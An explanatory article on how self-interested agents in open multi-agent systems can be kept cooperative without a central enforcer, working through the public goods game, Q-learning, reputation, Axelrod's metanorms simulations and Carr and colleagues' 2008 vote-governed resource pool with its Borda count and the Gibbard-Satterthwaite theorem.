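# Responsible behaviour among self-interested agents without a central enforcer: learning, reputation and voting

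## The problem and the three tools

A multi-agent system is a collection of decision-makers, usually computer programs, that act on their own information and pursue their own goals in a common environment. Many such systems depend on a shared resource, such as water in a reservoir, power on a local grid or computing time. Each member can gain by taking more than its share or contributing less, but if enough members do so, the resource runs out. Human societies often deal with this through an authority that watches and punishes. Since the 1980s, researchers have also asked whether members can restrain one another by remembering who behaved badly, voting on rules and on who receives resources, and learning which behaviour benefits them. Carr, Pitt and Artikis (2008), in *Peer Pressure as a Driver of Adaptation in Agent Societies*, combined all three in one simulated society.

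### Open systems

A system is open when agents built by different parties can join and leave it freely. Franks (2013) lists four properties of such systems in *Supporting cooperation and coordination in open multi-agent systems*. They have no central authority. Their agents hold equal authority, so none may command another. The agents may have different owners and designers, and therefore conflicting intentions and uneven abilities. A network of connections limits which agents deal with each other. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis add in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* that the agents have no common goal or common knowledge, and that a designer must expect both deliberate and accidental rule violations. These can be hard to tell apart, because an agent that draws too much water through a faulty meter looks much like one that steals.

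A system like this may have no central enforcer, meaning one party that can detect and punish rule-breaking regardless of what the members decide. Nobody owns all the agents, so nobody can rewrite the ones that misbehave. Franks concludes that a designer cannot mandate cooperative behaviour and may even struggle to identify individual agents. In the applications that interest Pitt and colleagues, such as vehicle networks, cloud computing and the management of water and energy, decisions must also be made too quickly and too often for a human operator. A program could replace the operator only if the agents' owners let it monitor every agent and stop any of them.

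Participants may have good reason to refuse a central enforcer. If it breaks down, the whole system can fail, and whoever controls it can favour their own agents. Carr and colleagues want systems that keep running when some agents break the specification, that limit decision-makers' power over others, and whose rules the participants can change by consent.

### The tragedy of the commons

The best-known account of what can go wrong comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin, in *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from his 1968 essay in *Science*. Hardin pictured a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the harm from the overgrazing it causes, so he bears only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and the other herdsmen, reasoning the same way,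 keep adding theirs until the pasture fails.

Hardin later limited the claim to an "unmanaged commons" in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He wrote that the damage spreads because selfish people gain an advantage over restrained people, some of whom then see that they are losing out and give up their restraint. The qualification matters because the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland and Japan that had managed shared resources under their own rules, without private ownership or central control.

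Economists study the same conflict with the linear public goods game, which Pitt and colleagues apply to systems whose members must supply the pool themselves. Each of n agents holds one unit of resource and decides how much of it to contribute, anywhere from 0 to 1. Then:

payoff = (a/n) × total contributions + b × (1 − own contribution)

where a is greater than b, and a/n is less than b. The agent receives an equal share of what the pool yields, plus whatever it earns from the part it kept back. Because a exceeds b, a unit in the pool produces more for the group than a unit in private hands. Because a/n is smaller than b, the agent that contributes the unit gets back less than it gave up.

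With five agents, a = 2 and b = 1, a contributed unit yields 2 for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor, who could have had 1 by keeping it. Each agent receives 2 if all five contribute and 1 if none does. If four contribute, the free-rider receives 0.4 × 4 + 1 = 2.6, while each contributor receives 1.6.

| Other agents that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
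|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Free-riding gives a payoff 0.6 higher in every row, so a selfish agent can choose it without guessing what the others will do. Five agents that reason this way end up with half of what they could have had.

Pitt and colleagues point out that an agent which takes a great deal now may empty the pool and get nothing later, so taking less can earn it more over time. But foresight alone does not solve the problem, because the long-run damage falls on everybody, as with overgrazing, and one agent's restraint will not prevent it if the others keep taking too much. A solution also needs a mechanism that makes an agent's later payoffs depend on its own conduct.

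### Learning, reputation and voting

Reinforcement learning allows an agent to find out from its own payoffs which conduct serves it best. In Q-learning, the method that Carr and colleagues use, the agent keeps a number for each action, its Q-value, as a running estimate of what the action pays. After a round the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards the payoff it has just received:

new Q = old Q + rate × (payoff − old Q)

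The full method keeps separate estimates for each situation and adds to each payoff a discounted estimate of what the agent can earn from the situation it reaches next. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally tries another to keep its estimates up to date.

Suppose an agent in the five-agent game has a Q-value of 2.6 for free-riding and 2 for contributing. The other members then shut it out of the pool whenever it free-rides, which leaves it with its private payoff of 1. At a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate for free-riding drops to 2.28, then 2.02, then 1.82, so after three rounds of exclusion contributing looks better. The agent doesn't need to be told about the penalty, but learning cannot create the penalty. In the game without exclusion, every agent tends to learn to free-ride under the same procedure.

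Reputation is a record or score of an agent's past conduct, which others use to decide how to treat that agent. Targeted penalties require such a record. Among agents that trade in pairs, the record may be enough by itself, since traders can avoid a known cheat. But in a common pool, an agent with a terrible record can keep drawing from the pool until somebody cuts it off.

The score is also only as accurate as the reports behind it. Franks argues that a lack of information about potential partners and the structure of the network both weaken reputation in open systems, and shows that gossip about reputations lessens these effects. Gossip helps less when witnesses have a reason to keep quiet. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the game theory, cites strong evidence that in 2006 and 2007 sellers retaliated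 against buyers who had rated them badly. In 2008 eBay began rating only sellers. An agent can also shed its record by leaving and coming back under a new identity, which is called whitewashing.

Voting combines agents' separate opinions into a joint decision, which can decide who draws from the pool. Under plurality voting, each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins even if most voters wanted something else. Under majority voting, an option needs more than half the votes to win. If nine agents split four, three and two over three proposed rules, the rule with four votes wins by plurality, but no rule has a majority. A second ballot between the top two could reverse the result.

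Voting does not guarantee responsible behaviour, though. A selfish majority can adopt a ruinous rule. If five agents each vote for themselves, every candidate gets one vote and the result does not show who deserves the resource. Carr and colleagues found plurality voting ineffective against selfishness in their setting and replaced it with the Borda count, which awards points by rank. No voting rule removes the problem entirely. Carr and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem for the claim that agents can manipulate any non-dictatorial vote by misstating their preferences, but the result they need is the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, which covers rules that pick a single winner from three or more options.

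The gaps suggest why a designer would want to use the tools together. Voters can withhold resources from an agent, using reputations to decide which one, and a learning agent can notice that its conduct is losing it resources. Whether the agent then has reason to change depends on whether it loses more than it gains from that conduct.

### When selfishness fails to pay

Let a selfish act bring a one-off gain g. With probability p the other members detect it, and if they do, the agent loses L in every later round. The agent gives a loss in the next round d times the weight of a loss now, with d between 0 and 1, and a loss in the round after that d² times the weight. These weights add up to d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1 − d). The expected loss is then p × L × d/(1 − d), and selfishness fails to pay when

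g < p × L × d/(1 − d)

With g = 1, p = 0.5, L = 2 and d = 0.9, the weights add up to 9 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 × 9 = 9, nine times the gain, even though half of all offences go unnoticed. The same test applies to an agent that plans to keep offending until it is caught, because each undetected round leaves it facing the same gamble. Wolitzky's condition is for a group in which everyone sees everything, and the factor p extends it to groups that miss some of what happens.

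L can be large because the victim need not punish alone. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, extended the theory of self-enforcing agreements from fixed partners to agents that keep changing partners. In his model, cooperation survives because agents that cheat one partner are sanctioned by others. He proved that a community can sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only its own experience, and that it can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if agents carry labels, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community systematically updates.

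Openness lowers the right-hand side of the inequality, because the weight d must reflect both the agent's patience and the chance that it will still be there next round. If an agent with a patience of 0.9 has an even chance of leaving after each round, and escapes the penalty when it leaves, d falls to 0.45. The expected loss in the example then drops from 9 to about 0.82, which is less than the gain. Forgiveness also reduces the expected loss, by shortening the penalty. At the original d of 0.9, a one-round penalty gives an expected loss of 0.9, which is too small to deter the offender, while a two-round penalty gives 1.71, which is enough.

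Mistaken blame can weaken deterrence even when punishment is frequent. If selfish agents are penalised with probability p and responsible agents suffer the same penalty with probability q, the deterrent depends on the difference p − q. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.45, the expected loss from turning selfish is only 0.05 × 2 × 9 = 0.9, and selfishness is again the better choice.

This weakness makes Kandori's result about agents that know only their own experience much less encouraging. The result relies on a strategy called contagion, in which everyone cooperates until a partner defects and then defects against all later partners, so that a single offence eventually spreads through the community and returns to the offender. Wolitzky reports that when he and Takuo Sugaya added a small, fixed chance that any given player always defects, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous population fell almost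 to the level of universal defection, however patient the players were. When some players always defect, one more selfish agent hardly changes what the others experience, and so hardly changes how they treat it. Letting players recognise one another does not restore cooperation if each pair meets too rarely. Gossip can, because partners who exchange opinions about everybody else pass on an amount of information that grows with the population. On this evidence, a large open system needs records that identify individuals and are passed between members. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation*, the threat of exclusion is already powerful in small groups whose members observe one another accurately.

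### Central functions without a central enforcer

Someone has to keep such records, but that party doesn't need the power to punish. eBay stores the ratings, but a seller with bad ratings loses business because buyers go elsewhere. Elections may also need a chair, an agent that collects and counts the votes without choosing whom to punish. The rule that Carr and colleagues study applies to a "resource controller", which must grant a request once it has enough votes. Members still have to place some trust in these parties, since a record-keeper can falsify records and a chair can miscount votes. But this isn't central enforcement as long as the members decide whom to penalise and the central party cannot override them.

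*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) made the economic case for this division of labour. Its example is the law merchant, the commercial law of medieval Europe, in circumstances where effective enforcement did not exist, according to a review by Almendares (2025), *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*. In a large community, it would cost too much for every trader to know every other trader's past, but a system of judges can make reputation work with far less information. Some researchers doubt that the law merchant was ever a legal code, so the paper is more reliable as a model than as history.

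According to Milgrom and colleagues, the judges in the model have to do more than provide information. They also have to induce merchants to behave honestly, to punish violators, to find out how others have behaved, to give evidence and to pay judgments against them, even though any of these might leave the individual merchant worse off. The inequality above assumes the loss L, but somebody has to inflict it. Since doing so can leave the punisher worse off, an agent that cares only about its own payoff would rather leave it to others.

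## Axelrod's norms game: who punishes when punishing is costly?

In "An Evolutionary Approach to Norms" (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a group whose members can break a norm for private gain and can punish each other for breaking it, but each punishment also leaves the punisher worse off. A norm is conduct that members expect of one another and may punish others for abandoning.

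### How the game works

In each round, each of 20 agents gets one chance to defect by breaking the norm. A defector gains 3 and each of the other 19 agents loses 1, so the group loses 16 overall. Before deciding, the agent learns S, the chance that any given agent will see the defection. The program draws S at random between 0 and 1 each time. An agent that sees a defection may punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 and the punisher loses 2. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) give these values for their re-implementation of the game in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*.

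An agent's strategy consists of two numbers, boldness and vengefulness. Boldness sets how much risk the agent accepts, and the agent defects whenever its boldness is higher than S. Vengefulness is the probability that the agent punishes a defection it has seen. Each starts at random on one of eight levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7.

Strategies spread according to their payoffs, without the agents working out which is best. Each generation lasts four rounds, after which the program compares the agents' total payoffs. Agents at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies of themselves, agents at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Axelrod kept the population at 20 without specifying how, so Galan and Izquierdo added or removed agents at random. Six binary digits encode each strategy, and each digit has a 1% chance of flipping when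 copied, which produces about one mutation per generation.

### When defection pays

Suppose average vengefulness is 0.1. Each of the 19 other agents sees a defection with probability S and then punishes it with probability 0.1. Each punishment takes 9 points from the defector, so the expected loss is 19 × S × 0.1 × 9 = 17.1 × S. Defection earns 3 points, so it has a positive expected payoff only if S is below 3/17.1, or about 0.175. If average vengefulness is 0.5, the limit drops to about 0.035.

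Agents multiply by doing better than others, however, so a defector also benefits from the harm it causes. Each of the others loses 1 from the defection and, on average, 2 × S × V from punishing it, where V is average vengefulness. The defector's lead over the others therefore changes by:

(3 − 171 × S × V) + (1 + 2 × S × V) = 4 − 169 × S × V

With V at 0.1, this is positive for any S below about 0.237. When S is between 0.175 and 0.237, a defector can expect to lose by defecting, but to lose less than everyone else.

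### Boldness falls, then returns

At the start, both traits average about 0.5. Boldness falls first because bold agents are punished often and leave few offspring. Vengefulness then falls because an agent loses 2 points each time it punishes and gains nothing directly, while an agent that ignores a defection loses nothing. Once few agents punish, a bold mutant can defect with almost no risk, and its descendants take over. Carr and colleagues quote Axelrod's description of this result as "a sad but stable state".

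Axelrod's own five runs, each lasting 100 generations, were less clear-cut. Two ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness, two ended with both traits low, and one ended with high vengefulness and very little boldness. *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar mixture from ten runs of that length. In runs of a million generations, the norm always collapsed.

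Galan and Izquierdo found the same in almost all of 1,000 long runs. They also proved that, with Axelrod's payoffs and traits that can take any value from 0 to 1, only full boldness with zero vengefulness is stable against a single mutant. Axelrod's mixed results therefore came from stopping his runs early.

### The metanorm

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm that requires agents to punish those who fail to punish violations. An agent that sees a defection and lets it pass now loses 9 each time another agent notices and punishes it, and the punisher loses 2. The chance of noticing is again S. The same vengefulness score governs both kinds of punishment, so an agent that readily punishes defectors also readily punishes those who let defections pass.

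When S and average vengefulness are both 0.5, an agent that looks away can expect to lose 18 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 9 = 40.5, while one that punishes the defector loses only 2.

The metanorm works much less well when few agents are vengeful. If all the others defect at every opportunity and never punish, an agent with full vengefulness sees half of their 19 defections on average, and loses 19 a round by punishing them. It also sees an average of 114 failures to punish, and loses another 228 by punishing those. It loses 247 a round in all, while each of the others loses only 58.5 to its punishments. Where everyone defects, an agent loses less with full vengefulness than with none only when the others' average vengefulness exceeds about 0.2.

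A random start averages near 0.5, well above that level. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

### Does the metanorm last?

Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, then varied its settings in further sets of 1,000 runs.

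| Version of the metanorms game | Generations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's settings | 100 | Norm almost always established |
| Axelrod's settings | 1,000,000 | Norm usually collapsed |
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | 200,000 | Faster and more lasting collapse |
| Penalty for not punishing, and the cost of imposing it, cut to a tenth | 200,000 | Quick and lasting collapse |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | 200,000 | Norm established in almost all runs |
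| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs | 200,000 | Quick collapse |

Mahmoud and colleagues report that the norm collapsed in nearly 70% of the million-generation runs. Axelrod's result holds for the length of run he tried, but the metanorm usually delays the collapse instead of preventing it.

The norm's success weakens the vengefulness that sustains it. When boldness is very low, agents defect only when S is tiny. Bystanders can then fail to punish with little risk of being caught, so vengefulness starts to fall. Often nobody defects at all, and then vengefulness doesn't affect payoffs and drifts at random. If it is low enough when a bold mutant appears, the norm collapses.

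This also explains the strange result in the table, where a larger reward for defecting protects the norm. An agent at the lowest level of boldness above zero, 1/7, defects only when S is below 1/7, so S averages 1/14 when it defects. The earlier formula, which leaves out penalties for bystanders, gives it an average lead of about 4 − 12V per defection. With a gain of 3 from defecting, such agents can spread only after V has dropped to about a third. With a gain of 10, the lead is about 11 − 12V, so they can spread when V is still about 0.9. Defections then continue while most agents are ready to punish, and bystanders who don't punish keep being penalised. Galan and Izquierdo suggest that metanorms may better protect norms that agents have strong reasons to break, because frequent violations keep the enforcers active.

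The smaller penalties in the table matter because Axelrod's are extreme. An agent can gain at most 3 in a round by defecting, yet it can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo consider their smaller penalties more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who arrives late but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about the lateness.

Axelrod's condition about the starting population also fails in the long run. Mutation can turn any population into any other, so the share of time the game spends in each state doesn't depend on where it began. According to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, the starting point would matter permanently only if there were no mutation.

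A computer system could plausibly run long enough to reach the collapse. At one round per second, Axelrod's 100 generations take less than seven minutes and a million take about 46 days. A million generations may be less relevant to human societies, since Galan and Izquierdo acknowledge that social conditions may change long before a model settles down.

### Metanorms on networks

Axelrod's game has no central enforcer, but the program that runs it compares everyone's payoffs, copies the winners' private strategies, and lets every agent observe every other. No member of an open system could do these things. Mahmoud and colleagues removed these features in a series of models.

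In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms over Interaction Topologies* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017), agents learn from their own gains and losses. An agent that scores below the average of its neighbours usually adjusts its strategy. It lowers its boldness if its defections have lost it more than they gained, and raises its vengefulness if it has lost more by not punishing than by punishing. Each adjustment is a step of 1/7. In 1% of cases the agent tries a random strategy instead. Agents harm, observe and punish only their neighbours, and an agent can penalise another for not punishing a defector only if it can observe both of them.

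Mahmoud and colleagues report that the norm also survived long runs when agents learned this way in a fully connected population. They attribute the earlier collapses partly to mutation.

They then placed 51 agents in a ring and varied how many neighbours each had, with ten runs of a million steps for each setting. With one neighbour on each side, both boldness and vengefulness ended fairly low, which left the population open to new defectors. With three on each side, boldness fell almost to zero, but vengefulness was still too low for the norm to count as established. Vengefulness approached its maximum only when each agent was connected to more than half of the population. Enlarging the population to as many as 1,001 agents, with three neighbours on each side, made no difference, because each agent's restraint depended on how many others could punish it.

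Replacing some of these links with random ones weakened enforcement. Neighbours in a ring tend to know each other's neighbours, so they can catch both defectors and bystanders. Random links break up these overlapping groups. Vengefulness fell as the number of random links grew, although boldness stayed near zero.

The norm failed altogether in scale-free networks, where a few agents, called hubs, have very many connections and most have only a few. Mahmoud and colleagues generated 1,000 such networks, each with 1,000 agents and five hubs, and in every one both traits ended near the middle of their range. Hubs saw so many defections that the cost of punishing drove their vengefulness down. Other agents then penalised them for not punishing, which drove it up again. Most other agents scored better than the hubs they were connected to, so they had no reason to change. Mahmoud and colleagues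 report that a different learning method, called dynamic policy adaptation, removed the violations in these networks too.

Agents in online exchanges can often observe even less. *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability* (Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, 2012) models a file-sharing network in which any agent may request a service from any other. The request travels along a path of intermediaries. If the provider defects, only the customer may punish it, and only the intermediaries can see whether the customer does.

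Punishment in this model grows with the offender's record. A customer sets the penalty by multiplying the number of defections it remembers from a provider by their share of all the interactions it remembers with that provider, looking back over at most 20. One defection and no good conduct gives a penalty of 1, less than the 3 the provider gained. Even against a provider that always defects, the customer must remember four defections before the penalty exceeds the gain, and few pairs meet that often in a network of 1,000 agents. In all 1,000 runs, both boldness and vengefulness ended high. Agents kept punishing because intermediaries penalised them if they didn't, but the punishments were too small to deter anyone.

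Mahmoud and colleagues then let the customer ask the intermediaries about the provider and average their assessments with its own. Boldness fell sharply and vengefulness stayed high. Agents were already punishing before this change, and sharing reputations made that punishment an effective deterrent.

The model assumes that communication is free and that every intermediary tells the truth. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that agents could have reason to be honest because the whole population gains from the norm. This argument is weak for self-interested agents, who defect even though the whole population gains when nobody does. A central server still tells agents where to find providers, but it plays no part in punishment.

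### What it costs to enforce a norm

Mahmoud and colleagues explain in their 2015 analysis why a collapsed norm rarely recovers: a lone punisher pays the whole cost of enforcement, and can survive only alongside enough others like it. Axelrod's payoffs show how many it needs. Suppose that some of the 20 agents always punish and never defect, while the rest always defect and never punish. Without the metanorm, their average payoffs per round are:

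| Number of punishers | Payoff of each punisher | Payoff of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −38 | −19.5 |
| 4 | −32 | −30 |
| 5 | −30 | −33.5 |
| 10 | −20 | −51 |

Punishers do worse than the defectors when there are four of them and better when there are five. But if one of the five stopped punishing and still did not defect, its loss would fall from 30 to 15. So even when there are enough punishers to do better than the defectors, they can still do worse than agents that neither defect nor punish.

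The metanorm penalises those agents, but it doesn't penalise anyone who fails to punish them. Axelrod's game avoids this problem by using one vengefulness score for both punishing defectors and punishing agents that let defectors go unpunished. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last without this link, because agents that obeyed it would gain an advantage by avoiding the costs of enforcing it. In an open system, whose agents come from different designers, nobody can guarantee such a link.

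A designer can instead reduce what agents lose by punishing, or reward them for monitoring one another. Carr and colleagues took the first approach in their voting pool, which they call a partial reconstruction of the norms game. Their agents punish an offender by ranking it lower on a ballot, which doesn't deduct a fixed amount from their own payoff.

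## A shared pool governed by votes: the 2008 design

In the pool that Carr and colleagues designed, members rank one another, and the rankings decide who may draw on the pool each round. Ranking an offender low takes no extra effort, because every member has to fill in a ballot anyway. The members also vote on how much support an agent needs before it receives anything.

### The pool and its threshold

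The design grew out of Carr and Pitt's *Adaptation of Voting Rules in Agent Societies* (2008), which described a pool whose members vote on who may use it. Because agents came and went, a voting rule that suited one round's members might not suit the next round's. Carr and Pitt let the members adapt the rule, aiming to keep them satisfied without using up the resource. In slides from September 2008, Carr and colleagues report that a population of responsible agents stabilised this system. The design in the slides adds selfish agents and lets each agent choose whether to behave responsibly or selfishly.

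Before each round, a chair asks which agents will take part. Each agent that agrees requests an amount R from the pool and must contribute a smaller offer, O, whether or not it later receives anything. An agent gets its full request if it wins at least τ votes, and otherwise gets nothing. Any surplus or debt in the pool carries over to the next round. To keep the model simple, Carr and colleagues hold the offers and requests constant.

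As an illustration, suppose that 15 agents each contribute 1 unit and request 2, and that the pool starts empty.

| Requests granted | Units paid out | Pool after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 30 | −15 |
| 10 | 20 | −5 |
| 7 | 14 | +1 |
| 3 | 6 | +9 |

If τ is too low, too many agents qualify. At τ = 0 all 15 do, and the pool falls by 15 units every round until it is bankrupt. If τ is too high, the pool fills up, but most members keep contributing and get nothing back, so they leave. Each departure also removes a vote, which makes the same τ harder for the remaining agents to reach.

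A threshold that lets seven agents win keeps the pool solvent. If the members take turns, each wins a little under half the time. Membership is still worthwhile for an agent that needs 2 units at once and has only 1 of its own, provided it can't save up.

### Voting on the threshold

Each round has four phases. In the first, the agents vote on the value of τ. Every agent present proposes a value, and the two most popular proposals go to a run-off.

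The run-off keeps responsible voters from losing because they split their support. Suppose that five of the 15 agents are selfish and propose τ = 0. The ten responsible agents all want a sensible value but disagree on which, so four propose 32, three propose 30 and three propose 34. In a single round of voting, 0 would win with five votes. In a run-off between 0 and 32, it would lose by 10 to 5. With eight selfish agents, however, 0 would win the run-off by 8 to 7, and every agent would then qualify, however the members ranked it. These numbers are illustrative, but the same problem arises in any run-off in which selfish agents outnumber responsible ones.

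The responsible agents need a majority of the agents present in that round. If all five selfish agents are present, at least six of the ten responsible agents must be too. In the model, each agent comes and goes according to a Markov chain, a random process in which its chance of being present next round depends on whether it is present now.

A colluding minority could also take both places in the run-off. If three selfish agents propose 0, two propose 1, and the ten responsible agents propose ten different values, the run-off is between 0 and 1, both ruinously low. Carr and colleagues claim only that at least one popular proposal will probably be closer to what the responsible voters want than a selfish one.

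Responsible agents disagree because they use different methods of prediction. After each allocation, the chair works out what the best threshold would have been. It ranks the agents from most to least popular and goes down the list to see how many requests the round's contributions could have met. The score of the last agent whose request could have been met becomes the benchmark. In the example, the contributions cover seven requests, so if the seventh agent scored 33, the best threshold was 33.

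Each agent holds several predictors, and each predictor is a weighted average of past benchmarks. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each past value, then divides each number by their total to obtain the weights:

predicted τ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the past benchmarks. Suppose the last three were 30, 36 and 33. A predictor with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives 6 + 18 + 9.9 = 33.9. Another, with weights of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, gives 15 + 6 + 11 = 32. If the next benchmark turns out to be 32, an agent that holds both will rank the second one higher.

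Carr and colleagues took the idea of varied predictors from the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem, in which people decide each week whether a bar will be too crowded to enjoy. If they all use the same forecast, they all go or all stay at home, and the forecast is wrong either way. In a version for NetLogo, a program for building simulations, people use randomly weighted predictors, and average attendance comes close to the level at which the bar becomes overcrowded.

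The bar problem is only loosely comparable to the pool. If everyone in the bar problem makes the same forecast, it turns out wrong, whereas voters in the pool can all choose the same good threshold without harm. Variety is still useful in the pool, because if every responsible agent made the same mistake, the run-off would offer no sensible alternative. But scattered proposals also make it easier for a colluding minority to take both places in the run-off.

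The chair can't choose who receives resources, but the predictors give it some influence. By reporting false benchmarks, it could push every responsible agent's proposal up or down. The chair calculates the benchmarks only because that makes the system simpler. Voting patterns are public, so members could check its figures.

### Requests and reputations

In the second phase, after seeing how everyone voted on τ, the agents make their offers and requests and update their opinions of one another. An agent disapproves of any other agent that voted for τ = 0 while the pool was in debt, so reputation is either good or bad.

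Carr and colleagues chose such an extreme offence because no responsible agent would commit it. The chance q of the rule punishing a responsible agent is therefore zero in the earlier test of whether an agent gains by being selfish, so mistaken blame doesn't weaken the deterrent.

The rule misses a lot, though, because an agent can vote for τ = 0 in every round that starts with a surplus and keep a good reputation. The better the members manage the pool, the fewer chances they get to find out who is selfish. But an agent commits this offence by voting, whether or not its side wins, so the others can identify a selfish minority before it can set a ruinous threshold.

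An agent that returns after an absence may also have no record of members that joined in the meantime, and the 2008 design has no way for agents to share opinions. Carr and colleagues suggested gossip as a next step. Pitt, Ramirez-Cano, Draief and colleagues later built a prototype that combines gossip, voting and norms to set rules and assign roles (*Interleaving multi-agent systems and social networks for organized adaptation*, 2011).

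### Why self-votes defeat plurality

In the third phase, the members vote on who receives resources. Carr and colleagues first tried plurality voting, in which each agent casts a fixed number of equal votes. It failed because an agent could vote for itself.

If each of the 15 agents casts two votes, each receives two on average, so a threshold that lets roughly half the members win will be close to two. Carr and colleagues report that in a responsible population with two votes each, the best τ stayed around two. A selfish agent can reach that threshold by giving itself both votes, even if every other member knows its record and refuses to support it.

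They replaced plurality with a version of the Borda count. Plurality counts only each voter's top choice, while the Borda count uses the whole ranking, according to lecture slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*. In the pool, about half the places earn points. If x places do, first place earns x points, the next earns x − 1, and so on down to 1. The threshold τ is now a minimum number of points.

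The count ignores repeated names, so a voter can't gain by listing itself more than once, and a voter that leaves its list incomplete is penalised. A selfish agent that puts itself first therefore gets at most x points from its own vote, far fewer than it needs. It has to get the rest from voters who know its reputation.

### A worked Borda count

Suppose there are 15 agents, five of them selfish, and the top seven places on each ballot earn from 7 points down to 1, for a total of 28. Responsible voters give the seven scoring places only to responsible agents, including themselves, in random order. Selfish voters put themselves first and rank everyone else at random.

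Each responsible ballot shares 28 points among ten responsible agents, an average of 2.8 each. Ten such ballots give each of them 28 points. A selfish ballot has 21 points left after its owner has taken 7, and spreads them over the other 14 agents, an average of 1.5 each. The expected totals are:

responsible agent: 10 × 2.8 + 5 × 1.5 = 35.5

selfish agent: 7 + 4 × 1.5 = 13

This too is illustrative arithmetic, and actual scores vary from round to round. A selfish agent can score at most 31, and only if all four other selfish agents happen to put it second. A threshold of 32 therefore shuts out every selfish agent. A responsible agent passes that threshold about two-thirds of the time, so on average between six and seven agents win each round, about as many as the pool can support. Since the order among responsible agents is random, they share the wins fairly evenly over time.

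A threshold of 32 suits only this number of voters. If the five selfish agents leave and ten responsible agents remain, five places on each ballot earn points, for a total of only 15. The average score also drops to 15, and almost nobody reaches 32. The members have to vote on τ every round because even a small change in attendance can make the previous value unworkable.

The Borda count wouldn't work without reputations. If responsible voters can't tell who is selfish and rank all 15 agents at random, an agent benefits from ranking itself first.

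| Responsible voters who recognise the selfish agents | Expected points, responsible agent | Expected points, selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| 2 of 10 | 28.0 | 27.9 |
| 5 of 10 | 30.8 | 22.3 |
| 10 of 10 | 35.5 | 13.0 |

The selfish agents lose their advantage once just two of the ten responsible voters recognise them as offenders. The system can therefore tolerate members with incomplete records, although a selfish newcomer has the advantage until somebody marks it. Under plurality voting, even perfect records would not help, because a selfish agent doesn't need anyone else's votes.

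Carr and colleagues assume that selfish agents are "loyal to no one", and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If the five selfish agents instead ranked one another just below themselves, each would expect 25 points and each responsible agent 29.5. With seven colluding agents and eight responsible ones, every agent would expect 28. A minority too small to win the run-off on τ could therefore still do as well as the majority in the allocation.

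An agent could also vote sensibly on τ but always put itself first in the allocation. If one of the ten responsible agents did this, its expected score would rise from 35.5 to 39.7. It would also keep its good reputation, because nobody would have reason to disapprove of its τ votes. The 2008 agents can't mix behaviours this way because each is either wholly responsible or wholly selfish. Carr and colleagues propose finer degrees of selfishness as further work.

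A selfish majority causes harm through the vote on τ rather than through the allocation. With eight selfish agents, seven responsible ones and no collusion, a responsible agent would still expect 40 points and a selfish one 17.5. But the eight selfish agents can vote to set τ to 0, and then no agent needs any points.

### What a better voting rule could not fix

Carr and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem where they need the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking. Rovatsos writes in *Agent-Based Systems* that when there are more than two outcomes, only dictatorships satisfy both the Pareto condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Pareto condition requires the group to prefer one outcome to another if every voter does. Independence requires the group's ranking of two outcomes to depend only on how voters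 rank those two. The Borda count violates independence, because when voters move a third outcome up or down their rankings, the group's order of the other two can reverse. Neither condition concerns whether voters report their rankings truthfully.

Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the result about truthfulness, which Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, states for rules that turn the voters' rankings into a single winner. Suppose that:

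- there are at least three alternatives, and each of them wins for some combination of ballots
- voters may hold any ranking of the alternatives
- no voter can ever get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking

Then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite always wins. So under every non-dictatorial rule that meets the first two conditions, a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot.

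The lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) begin the proof with two voters. One step shows that if both prefer a to b, a rule that never rewards lying cannot choose b. Suppose it did, and both voters then moved a to the top of their ballots. Everything that was below b would still be below it, so under such a rule b would still win. But a must win when both voters rank it first, which is a contradiction. Further steps show that the same voter's first choice must always win.

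The theorem fails if any of its conditions is missing. For example, in a majority vote between two alternatives, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Endriss also notes that the theorem does not cover random rules. If the chair drew one ballot at random and chose the top candidate on it, each voter would do best to name its true favourite, and no voter would be a dictator.

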